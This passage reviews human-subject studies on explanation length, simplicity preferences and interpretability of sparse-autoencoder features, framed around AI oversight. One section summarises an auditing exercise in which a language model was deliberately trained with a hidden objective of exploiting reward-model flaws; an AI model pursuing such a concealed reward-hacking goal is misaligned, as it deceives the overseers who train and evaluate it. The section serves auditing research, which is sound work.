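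Explanations of image classifiers are closer to a list of active features. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that give each visual concept in a set a weight. In one example, the weights for "bedroom" include +4.2 for a bed, −1.3 for a sofa and +0.8 for a windowpane. If a photo contains those three listed concepts and no others, its bedroom score is 4.2 − 1.3 + 0.8 = 3.7. The explanation predicts the type of scene with the highest score.

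The 125 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw a photo and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked each concept as present or absent. The interface used their answers to score four types of scene. The participants then chose the type they thought the model had predicted. A separate group saw ten example images for each type of scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model |
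|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

Each extra concept added about 1.2 seconds, which isn't surprising, since participants had to judge every one. With longer lists, they also missed more of the concepts that were in the photos. But the added concepts may have been harder to spot, so the drop in recognition could come from the kind of concept as well as the number.

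The way Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy probably explains why it stayed near 64% even as people missed more and more concepts. For the three concept groups, they used the scene that a computer scored highest from the concepts participants had marked, rather than the scene participants chose. Mistakes in marking concepts therefore affected accuracy only if they changed which scene scored highest. Missing the bed would take 4.2 points off the bedroom score and could easily change the result. But the full bedroom explanation has 37 concepts, many with weights of 0.5 or less. If the longer lists in the experiment had similar weights, people could miss many of the added concepts without changing the result.

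The stable score is weak evidence that people understood the longer explanations as well as the shorter ones. Participants who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100% even without knowing why a sofa counts against a bedroom, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photos for which the correct concepts gave the model's actual prediction. The groups were also small, so if the reported spread reflects differences between participants, the true difference in score between 8 and 32 concepts could be about ten percentage points in either direction.

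Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, but this limit rests partly on what people said they preferred. After the main task, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's predictions, and chose the size they liked best. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts. Among the smaller sizes, recognition was already worse at 16 than at 8, and it did not drop suddenly at 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that developers who are debugging a model may accept more complexity than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

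### Counting the steps a reader must perform

The size of an explanation can be a poor guide to the work it takes to use it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations needed to get from an input to an answer. Their example is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about two numbers. One input reaches an answer after five questions and another after ten. Each question takes three operations (fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended and making the comparison), and reaching the answer takes two more. The inputs therefore need 17 and 32 operations, even though the tree is the same size for both. An average count of active features can similarly hide differences in the work needed for individual inputs.

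Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression (which converts a weighted sum into a probability) and a neural network with only two to five inputs and a few hidden neurons. Participants did the calculations for one example, then answered a "what if" question about a slightly different example while looking at their earlier work. Both tasks had yes-or-no answers, so someone guessing would get each one right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time. The analysis covered the 930 people who passed a basic addition check and said they had fully tried.

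| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the "what if" question | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People took longer on all three models as the number of operations rose, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. They also made more mistakes on decision trees as operations increased, but accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models. Slack and colleagues suggest that the range of operation counts may have been too narrow for these two models, or that some participants never understood the task.

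The researchers also warn that people may struggle with models that take more than 100 operations. However, only neural networks took that many operations in the study, so the difficulty could come from the kind of calculation rather than the number of steps. Multiplying decimals is harder than deciding which of two numbers is bigger, although each counts as one operation.

The decision trees may have produced a clearer effect because each step depends on the one before. A person who makes one wrong choice will usually get the wrong answer. If people choose correctly 98% of the time at each branch, they will follow the whole path correctly about 90% of the time with five branches and 82% with ten. But someone who misreads an irrelevant line in the alien rules can still get the right answer.

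### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments give no simple rule about length either. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people used either rules or a list of weights to predict a model's decisions about wines or mushrooms. The paper reports that the complexity of the explanations had no significant effect, so its analysis leaves complexity out. The form of the explanation did matter. People with rules did significantly better when they could see them than when they had to remember them, while weights seemed easier to absorb. Weights worked better for wines, and rules worked better for mushrooms.

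*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people were best at spotting wrong answers to reasoning questions when the answers were of medium length. The study asked 24 people to judge answers written by ChatGPT, which were 42 to 150 words long. The researchers had put a wrong conclusion into seven of the 15 answers. People correctly rejected an estimated 54% of the wrong answers of medium length, but only 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. They accepted 71% to 81% of the right answers, depending on length. The finding is fragile because the researchers did not write short, medium and long answers to the same question. Each length group contained only two or three wrong answers on average, so one unusually easy question could have produced the higher score for medium length. The margins of error for the three lengths also overlap.

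People may prefer shorter explanations whether or not they understand them better. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a study in which a computer scheduled meetings for four people and justified the schedule by listing some of their preferences. In one group, 64.1% of participants found the version with fewer preferences easier to understand, but this figure doesn't show whether that version led to more correct answers.

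Rearranging an explanation can also save time. In *Less or More* (2025), people who received a language model's recommendations on a very small screen acted sooner when the explanation was clearly structured than when it was unstructured text. There was no significant difference in how well they understood the AI. They were fastest with no explanation at all, so speed alone is a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

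*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) concludes that people probably don't read explanations in detail when the task is easy and the AI's suggestion matches their own view. Participants spent longer on text and bar charts than on other kinds of explanation, and text and bar charts were also more likely to change their minds. However, the explanations differed in form as well as length, and changing one's mind is only an improvement if the new answer is better. Still, a very short explanation might save time by making it easier for people to carry on without thinking.

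### When a count predicts mistakes

The number of items predicts fairly well how long people will take, at least when they have to deal with each one, but it predicts mistakes less well. The clearest link between size and mistakes is in decision trees, where every step depends on the last. Halford and colleagues' results on interacting variables are consistent with this. For someone reading an attribution graph, the number of steps they must follow in order may therefore matter more than the total number of nodes. None of these experiments tested this on a real circuit.

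These studies also gave short explanations an advantage by making them as faithful as long ones. In the alien experiments, two rules described the imaginary system as completely as ten. Slack and colleagues' participants worked through the model itself, and Ramaswamy and colleagues left out every photo for which the explanation gave the wrong prediction. A shortened list of active features may be less faithful than the full list.

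In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people made 20 practice predictions about an AI's decisions and got feedback after each. People given fully correct explanations were reliably better than chance from the seventh prediction on, but those given explanations that were 85%, 70% or 55% correct never were. If explanations of neural networks work similarly, an overseer who saves half a minute by reading a shorter but less accurate list could end up unable to predict the model better than chance.

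## Whether simpler explanations help people catch a model's mistakes

The length experiments mostly tested whether people could work out what a rule or model implied, but someone overseeing a model must also know when to disagree with it. The most direct evidence on this comes from a study of apartment prices. People found it easiest to predict the output of a short, fully visible model, but seeing how it worked made them worse at correcting a large error it made.

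### Apartment prices from two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its square footage and number of bedrooms. Nearly everyone also saw a price predicted by a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results.

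These inputs are the "features" in this study, and they are facts about an apartment rather than directions in a network. Some people had a model that used only two of the facts, and others had one that used all eight. Some saw the weights (an open model), while others saw only the prediction (a black box). The two-feature model worked like this:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

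The researchers matched the two models so that their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, agreed on all but one apartment. Differences in people's behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how much of the model they saw and how many features it used.

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the sale price themselves. The model was more accurate than the people on ordinary apartments, so they were right to stay close to its predictions. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high, because neither model compares the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms.

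People with the open two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, and they would have been more accurate if they had copied them. They also reported 0.25 points more confidence in their model on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in a repeat of the experiment.

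On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was new | Did seeing the weights make people worse at correcting the overpriced apartments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to resemble the rest of the US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they heard about the model | No significant difference |
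| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only, and half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Showing the weights, rather than the number of features, made people worse at catching the model's mistakes. In the first experiment, showing the weights had a significant effect on the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.003), but the number of features did not (p = 0.29). The same harm appeared in the fourth experiment, where the formula had only two features. The number of features did have a significant effect on that apartment in the second and third experiments (p = 0.045 and p = 0.001), though the paper's text doesn't specify whether two or eight worked better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues judged that the effect was not strong overall.

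They suggest that the weights overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the strange layout. Two weights and a constant seem too little to overload anyone, but even a short formula can draw attention away from the apartment itself. Another possible cause is anchoring, the pull of a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who saw the open two-feature model guessed well, so for the overpriced apartment they started from a number that was too high. People with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, and they guessed lower. Being good at simulation may therefore have made people worse at correcting the error.

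Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the harm returned. That experiment also warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and the gap between the open model and the black box was no longer significant. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining gap had a p-value of 0.10, so the warning may not have removed it completely.

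The third experiment also measured "weight of advice", which is how far people moved from their first guess towards the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the eight-feature black box either.

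One result does seem to favour fewer features. In the first two experiments, people found the open eight-feature model hardest to predict, departed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the largest pricing errors with it. But the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the data and had not preregistered a test of it. That model also subtracted money for each extra room, to offset what it had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms. People may have distrusted it because of that odd weight rather than because it used eight features.

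The study tested one kind of model on one task with people who were not experts. The weights did help the researchers, who saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom and used this to design apartments that it would overprice. Someone looking for ways a model could fail may get more from its internals than someone using it to finish a task.

### Complete and simplified explanations

A much smaller study suggests that simplifying an explanation can leave people with a wrong idea of how a system works. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper, and asked after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. The system looked for artists who were popular with similar listeners, then used 100 decision trees to pick songs by those artists.

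The explanations varied in soundness (how true each part was) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). The least sound version replaced the 100 trees with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. The least complete version left out the overview of the process and showed only five of the 15 similar listeners. The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements about the system from correct ones.

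Three of the four highest scorers had explanations that were both very sound and very complete. Most people whose explanations were moderately sound and moderately complete scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that combination to be the best compromise. People with sound but incomplete explanations also scored badly. People studied the complicated trees at length, and those with the soundest explanations expressed more than twice as many doubts and questions as the others.

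The one-feature rules combined with a full overview of the system gave the second-highest average score, and people found these explanations the most worthwhile for the effort. But the three lowest trust scores also came from the people who saw them. One person complained, "It says loudness again". They also doubted that the explanation covered everything important, although it covered more of the system than most. They could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the explanation was false or incomplete.

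The study had only four or five people in each group and no statistical tests, so its results can only suggest a pattern. The more complete explanations also included different kinds of information, such as the overview, so the study is better evidence for explaining how the parts fit together than for listing more features.

### Which explanations people prefer

People's preferences among explanations matter to oversight because someone who finds an explanation satisfying may stop looking for a better one. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain two symptoms in an alien patient. One disease caused both symptoms, and two others caused one each. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

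That choice is reasonable if all three diseases are equally common, so Lombrozo told other students how many aliens had each one. In one version, 50 of the 750 aliens had the single disease, while 250 and 220 had the other two. If those two occur independently, 750 × (250/750) × (220/750) ≈ 73 aliens have both. The pair is then about one and a half times as likely as the single disease, but 61% of the students still chose the single disease. When the pair was ten times as likely, 39% still did. Overall, the students behaved as if, before considering the numbers, they thought one cause was about four times as likely as two.

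The preference mostly disappeared when the students didn't have to work out the probability themselves. After Lombrozo told a new group that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose the single disease. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, a later study that also stated the combined probability, found little or no effect of simplicity. The preference also depends on how the causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found it strongest when one cause could explain two independent effects in place of two causes. It was weaker when people had only one effect to explain, and it reversed in one arrangement.

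Choosing a simple explanation may also distort what people remember. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, students watched individual test results instead of reading totals, then picked an explanation and estimated how common each disease was. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely an explanation as the single disease, students who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of the aliens had it, while the others estimated 8%. Lombrozo argues that the choice caused the overestimate, because the error appeared only when the single disease was an unlikely explanation. An overseer who decides that one feature caused an output might similarly overestimate how often that feature matters.

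People do not always favour the shorter option, however. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish comprehensible rules, which people apply with few mistakes, from plausible ones, which people are likely to accept. They showed people 158 pairs of rules, most of which contained a short rule and a longer one, and collected 1,002 judgments of which rule seemed more plausible. In one pair, the first rule identified an edible mushroom by its smell alone, and the second used four properties, including gill size and spore colour. Longer rules seemed more plausible for mushrooms and for the quality of life in cities, but length made no significant difference for traffic accidents or films.

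Some of this preference may come from misreading the word "and". Each added condition makes a rule apply to fewer cases, but a reader may think that "capitals and ports" includes every capital and every port. When Fürnkranz and colleagues screened out people who misread "and" this way, the preference for length disappeared in the rules about cities. It remained in those about mushrooms, though the correlation between length and plausibility fell from 0.37 to 0.28.

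What a person already knows may matter too. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was familiar, but preferred smaller ones for choosing contact lenses, a subject they knew little about. This would make sense if readers fit familiar details into chunks they already have.

Consumers also seem willing to accept some extra detail. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) ran two studies, with 216 and 960 people, comparing explanations that listed three features with ones that listed six. A feature might be a website that someone had visited before seeing an advertisement. People preferred six features for advertisements and for all loan decisions except refusals of small loans, where the difference was not significant. Participants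 chose on behalf of an imaginary customer, and the researchers did not test whether six features helped anyone understand the decisions better.

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*. They propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In one of their studies, 286 people read short stories, such as one about a university that had either one recent success or three. Participants expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when the story had three details, rating its expected complexity 5.6 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.0 for one detail. If the same is true of AI systems, a brief explanation may seem right for a brief output, such as a refusal, even though a very large computation produced it.

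### How a short explanation can seem sufficient

An explanation can account for one output and still leave out the features that will decide the next one. Suppose a model approves a loan when a score reaches 5. An applicant gets +3 for a steady income, +2.5 for long employment and +0.3 for each of ten features related to their neighbourhood, for a total of 8.5. The two strongest features add up to 5.5, which is enough for approval, so an explanation that lists only those two seems complete even though it omits the neighbourhood features.

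Suppose someone with the same income and employment lives elsewhere and gets −0.3 for each of the ten features. The total is 2.5, and the model refuses the loan. A person who had read the short explanation would expect an approval and would have no reason to suspect that the model takes neighbourhoods into account. Lombrozo's participants may also have favoured an explanation because it seemed sufficient. Of those who chose the single disease in the first experiment, 39% justified their choice by saying it was enough to explain both symptoms.

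Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of the rule that an animal with a trunk is an elephant. The rule is a quick way to recognise elephants, but it doesn't describe their size, skin or ears. Similarly, a feature that separates two outputs on one prompt may give an overseer little other information about the model's behaviour.

Readers may also infer incorrect information that an explanation does not explicitly convey. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* and propose pairing explanations to reduce these misunderstandings. In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, every participant assumed at some point that the music system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs.

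A perfectly faithful explanation can still omit the most important fact, because it lists what the model used, not what it should have used. The two-feature price formula never mentions bedrooms, so someone reading it would get no hint that three bathrooms are too many for a one-bedroom apartment. A list of active SAE features has the same limitation. If a model ignores a warning in its input, the list may not include any feature that would alert the overseer, who would have to notice the warning independently.

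### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

People have used SAE features successfully in an exercise much closer to real oversight. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. They first trained the model on documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

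The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three of the four found the objective, using methods that included examining SAE features, searching the training data and trying to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth could prompt the model and read its answers, but had no access to its internals or training data.

The exercise shows that skilled people can use SAE features as part of a successful investigation, but not how much the features contributed. The team that failed had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, and the lack of either could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would give some teams everything except the SAE. With only four teams and one planted objective, the exercise also can't show how often such audits would succeed.

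The result provides even less evidence about sparsity, because the researchers did not compare SAEs with different active counts. For an auditor searching for suspicious features, the active count probably matters less than whether the dictionary contains a feature related to the hidden objective and whether that feature is described accurately enough to be found. To test the effect of sparsity, researchers could give similar teams SAEs trained on the same model with different active counts, then compare how many planted problems each team finds.

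## Which features people can interpret when tested

An auditor who finds a suspicious feature still has to work out what it represents. Researchers have tested how well people can do this by having them rate features, describe them or predict what will activate them. If sparsity makes features clearer, people should do better with features that fire rarely, or with features from an SAE with a low active count. There is little sign that people do better with rarely firing features, and tests with people have hardly examined the effect of active count.

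### Early ratings of language-model features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked people to rate the interpretability of neurons and SAE features in a small language model from 0 to 100. For each neuron or feature, the raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose predicted probabilities changed most when the researchers switched it off, and passages with its activations shaded. The raters also wrote a description of each one.

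Some of the neurons and features were chosen at random, and others were the 30 with the largest effect on one of two tasks. In the grammar task, the model had to choose a verb form after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like". In the profession task, a classifier built on the model guessed people's professions from their biographies.

| What people rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
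| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most influential in the grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most influential in the profession task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Random SAE features scored about 20 points higher than random neurons, but the features that mattered most in the profession task scored almost 29 points higher than random features from the same collection of SAEs. Many of the features in the profession task responded to gendered names or pronouns, which are easy to recognise. How easily people can interpret a feature may therefore depend at least as much on what it responds to as on whether it comes from an SAE. The comparison is rough because the SAEs' active counts ranged from 3 to 215, depending on which part of the model they described, and the most influential features may have come from a different mix of SAEs than the random ones.

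The ratings also don't show whether people understood the features correctly. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. A rater who makes this mistake may still give the feature a high score. Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, but they recruited them from an online channel for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so the raters weren't typical members of the public.

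Even if the ratings were perfect, comparing neurons with SAE features couldn't show how much sparsity contributes to interpretability. An SAE replaces the neurons with a different set of directions, and in this study it had 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions. Raters might prefer SAE features because they fire less often, because their directions match patterns in the data better, or because having more directions leaves room for more specific concepts. To isolate the effect of sparsity, researchers would need to compare SAEs that differ mainly in how many features are active at once.

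Two blinded tests from 2024 came closer to this by comparing SAE designs. The first compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones. A Gated SAE decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, which keeps the L1 penalty from shrinking feature strengths. Five raters judged features from one language model and seven judged features from another, 342 features in all, without knowing which design each came from. They answered "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2) to whether each feature was interpretable. Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, so the difference may be due to chance.

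The second test added the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each feature its own threshold and treats any weaker activation as zero. Five raters gave 405 ratings to features from 81 SAEs, and the Gated, JumpReLU and TopK designs all did about equally well. The researchers had chosen SAEs with about 20, 75 or 150 active features, so the ratings could also be used to study sparsity. However, the main comparison was between designs and combined the three sparsity levels, each of which had only 135 ratings. If raters approved of about half the features, the margin of error at each level would be about eight percentage points, so only a large effect would be detectable.

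More recent work has also had people judge features from SAEs with different numbers of active features, but without comparing results across those numbers. *C²R* (2026) had three people predict the activations of 30 features from SAEs with five different active counts, to check a language model's scores against human ones.

### Whether rarely active units are easier to interpret

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested directly whether people find rarely active units easier to interpret. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models, and about 76,000 passed quality checks. The units were the networks' own, not SAE features. Most of the models were convolutional networks, in which a unit responds to the same pattern at every position in an image and produces a map of where the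 pattern appears.

For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between models. They did worse when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

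Zimmermann and colleagues found no strong relationship between how rarely a unit fired and how well people did when tested on it, even though a unit that rarely fires might respond to one particular thing that people can easily spot. They measured how rarely each unit fired in two ways. The first was the share of positions in the unit's activation map with no positive activation, averaged over a large set of images, which had only a weak and statistically non-significant relationship with how well people did. The second was the share of images that produced no positive activation anywhere in the map, which had no strong relationship with it either.

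This result makes sense because the images that activate a rarely firing unit don't necessarily have anything obvious in common. A unit that fires on one image in a thousand might respond to a mixture of corn, keyboards and fur, while one that fires whenever there is blue sky is active much more often but is easy to describe.

Both measures describe the firing rate of a single unit, not how many units are active together, so the result bears on the active count only indirectly. An SAE's active count is the sum of all its units' firing rates, which means that lowering the count while keeping the dictionary the same size lowers the average firing rate. If rare firing doesn't make a unit clearer, a lower count would have to help in some other way, such as by changing which directions the SAE learns.

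The test was also easy, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues made it harder for two of the models by using images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and later from the 95th and 85th. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. The units people understood best in the easy version were not necessarily the ones they understood best in the harder versions. An overseer will mostly see features at ordinary strengths, and recognising a feature's most extreme examples may not be enough to interpret it at those strengths.

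### How people can pass the test without understanding

Another weakness of the choice between two images is that people can sometimes find the answer by elimination. If the images that barely activate a unit all show corn, and one of the two new images also shows corn, the other is probably correct. Someone can choose it without knowing what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this weakness with a control experiment.

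To measure this, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give people almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have been right 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, an older type of vision network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together.

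This flaw can change which model seems easier to understand. In the original study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Against the new baselines, those scores are about 23 and 27 points above chance, respectively, so ViT-B/32 now seems easier to understand.

The same problem could hide a link between how rarely a unit fires and how well people understand it. Some units may have scored well only because the images that didn't activate them were easy to recognise, which would add noise to any comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues' results are still evidence against a strong link, but they don't rule out a modest one.

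Some evidence also favours sparsity. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that adding a sparsity penalty when training a vision model improved its interpretability overall. The researchers measured interpretability using computed scores for properties such as clarity, which they had compared with human judgements. But the penalty can change what the network learns as well as how often its units fire, so the improvement can't be credited to the firing rate alone.

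### Directions found by clustering

K-means clustering, like an SAE, can find directions that look more meaningful than neurons. It sorts inputs into a chosen number of groups with similar activations, and the centre of each group can serve as a direction. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compared k-means with an SAE on an early layer of a vision network.

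They took the five images that activated each direction most and used another network, rather than human judges, to calculate how similar the images were to one another. The scores are in arbitrary units, and higher is better. K-means averaged −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. The SAE directions scored higher than the individual neurons.

K-means puts each input in exactly one group, so in one sense its active count is one, lower than that of almost any SAE. This result therefore isn't simply evidence against sparsity. Gao and colleagues' warning about dictionaries with one active feature per input also applies to K-means. The images in a group may look very much alike without showing the reader which parts of an image the network is using or how it combines them.

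The scoring method probably also favours k-means. Images in the same group have similar activations, so they are likely to look alike, which raises the score. The similarity measure also matched people's choices only moderately well, reaching at most 0.71 for the early layers of a similar network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later introduced an automated measure that correlates well with the human results.

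Klindt and colleagues also found that clusters scored higher than neurons even in an untrained network. Some of the advantage must therefore come from the images and the clustering method rather than from concepts the network learned in training. An overseer who examines a clear-looking direction may learn more about the data than about how the model behaves.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

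Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by elimination and used them to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained to classify labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text.

For each model, the researchers trained a TopK SAE that kept 38 features active on each image patch. The dictionary had 3,840 features for the small ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. They then took 559 photographs from different categories and picked the three features that contributed most to classifying each one, excluding any active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model.

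Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic image and nine photographs that activated it strongly, along with heatmaps showing which parts of the photographs activated it. In the click task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. In the description task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

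The click score depends on how strongly the feature was active at the chosen spot, compared with the rest of the photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the photograph's average. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If 60% of the pixels in a photograph are weaker than average, a click on a pixel stronger than 90% of the photograph scores 0.875, and a click on one stronger than only 30% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average strength always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

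A person clicking at random would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, not exactly 0.5. When a feature is concentrated in a small area, a few very strong pixels raise the average, so most of the photograph is below it and m is high. Random clicking therefore scores lower on these features, averaging 0.30 when m is 0.9, compared with 0.45 when m is 0.6.

Colin and colleagues scored descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the parts of the nine photographs that activated the feature most, measured with a version of CLIP. Unrelated descriptions average about 0.19 on this measure. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

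| Model | Click score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B's features were easier to interpret than those of the four similarly sized models trained without category labels. This may be partly because the researchers selected features for their role in sorting photographs into categories, which is close to what ViT-B had learned to do. The gap might be smaller for features that matter for other tasks.

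The five larger models had the same active count and dictionary size, yet their click scores ranged from 71 to 86, so something other than the active count must explain the difference. The SAEs' reconstruction quality doesn't explain it either. SigLIP's SAE captured 90% of the variation in the activations and ViT-B's only 72%, but people understood ViT-B's features much better.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model's features. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though that model had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. Across the six models, confidence had a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Confidence may be more useful for comparing answers about the same model. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people's more confident answers were more often correct for almost every model when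 the examples were real photographs. With synthetic examples, this was true of at most two models.

### Features that cover a small area and match human categories

The best predictor of the scores was locality, or how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues calculated it from a feature's heatmap, treating the heatmap as a list x of n pixel values:

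H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In an image with four pixels, if only one is active, H is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. If two are equally active, H is about 0.59, and if all four are equally active, H is 0.

Models with higher average locality scored better on all three measures. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, was 0.91 for click scores, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. One likely reason is that a small area gives people something definite to look at, such as a beak or a wheel. When a feature covers most of a photograph, people have to guess which of many things it responds to. The random-click calculation makes it unlikely that locality is linked to click scores only because small targets are easier to hit.

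The formula measures how few pixels are active, but not whether they are next to each other. Four active pixels in the corners of an image get the same value as four in a cluster. So Colin and colleagues also measured how compressible the heatmaps were, since clustered pixels take less space to store. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to score better, but only the link with agreement was statistically significant.

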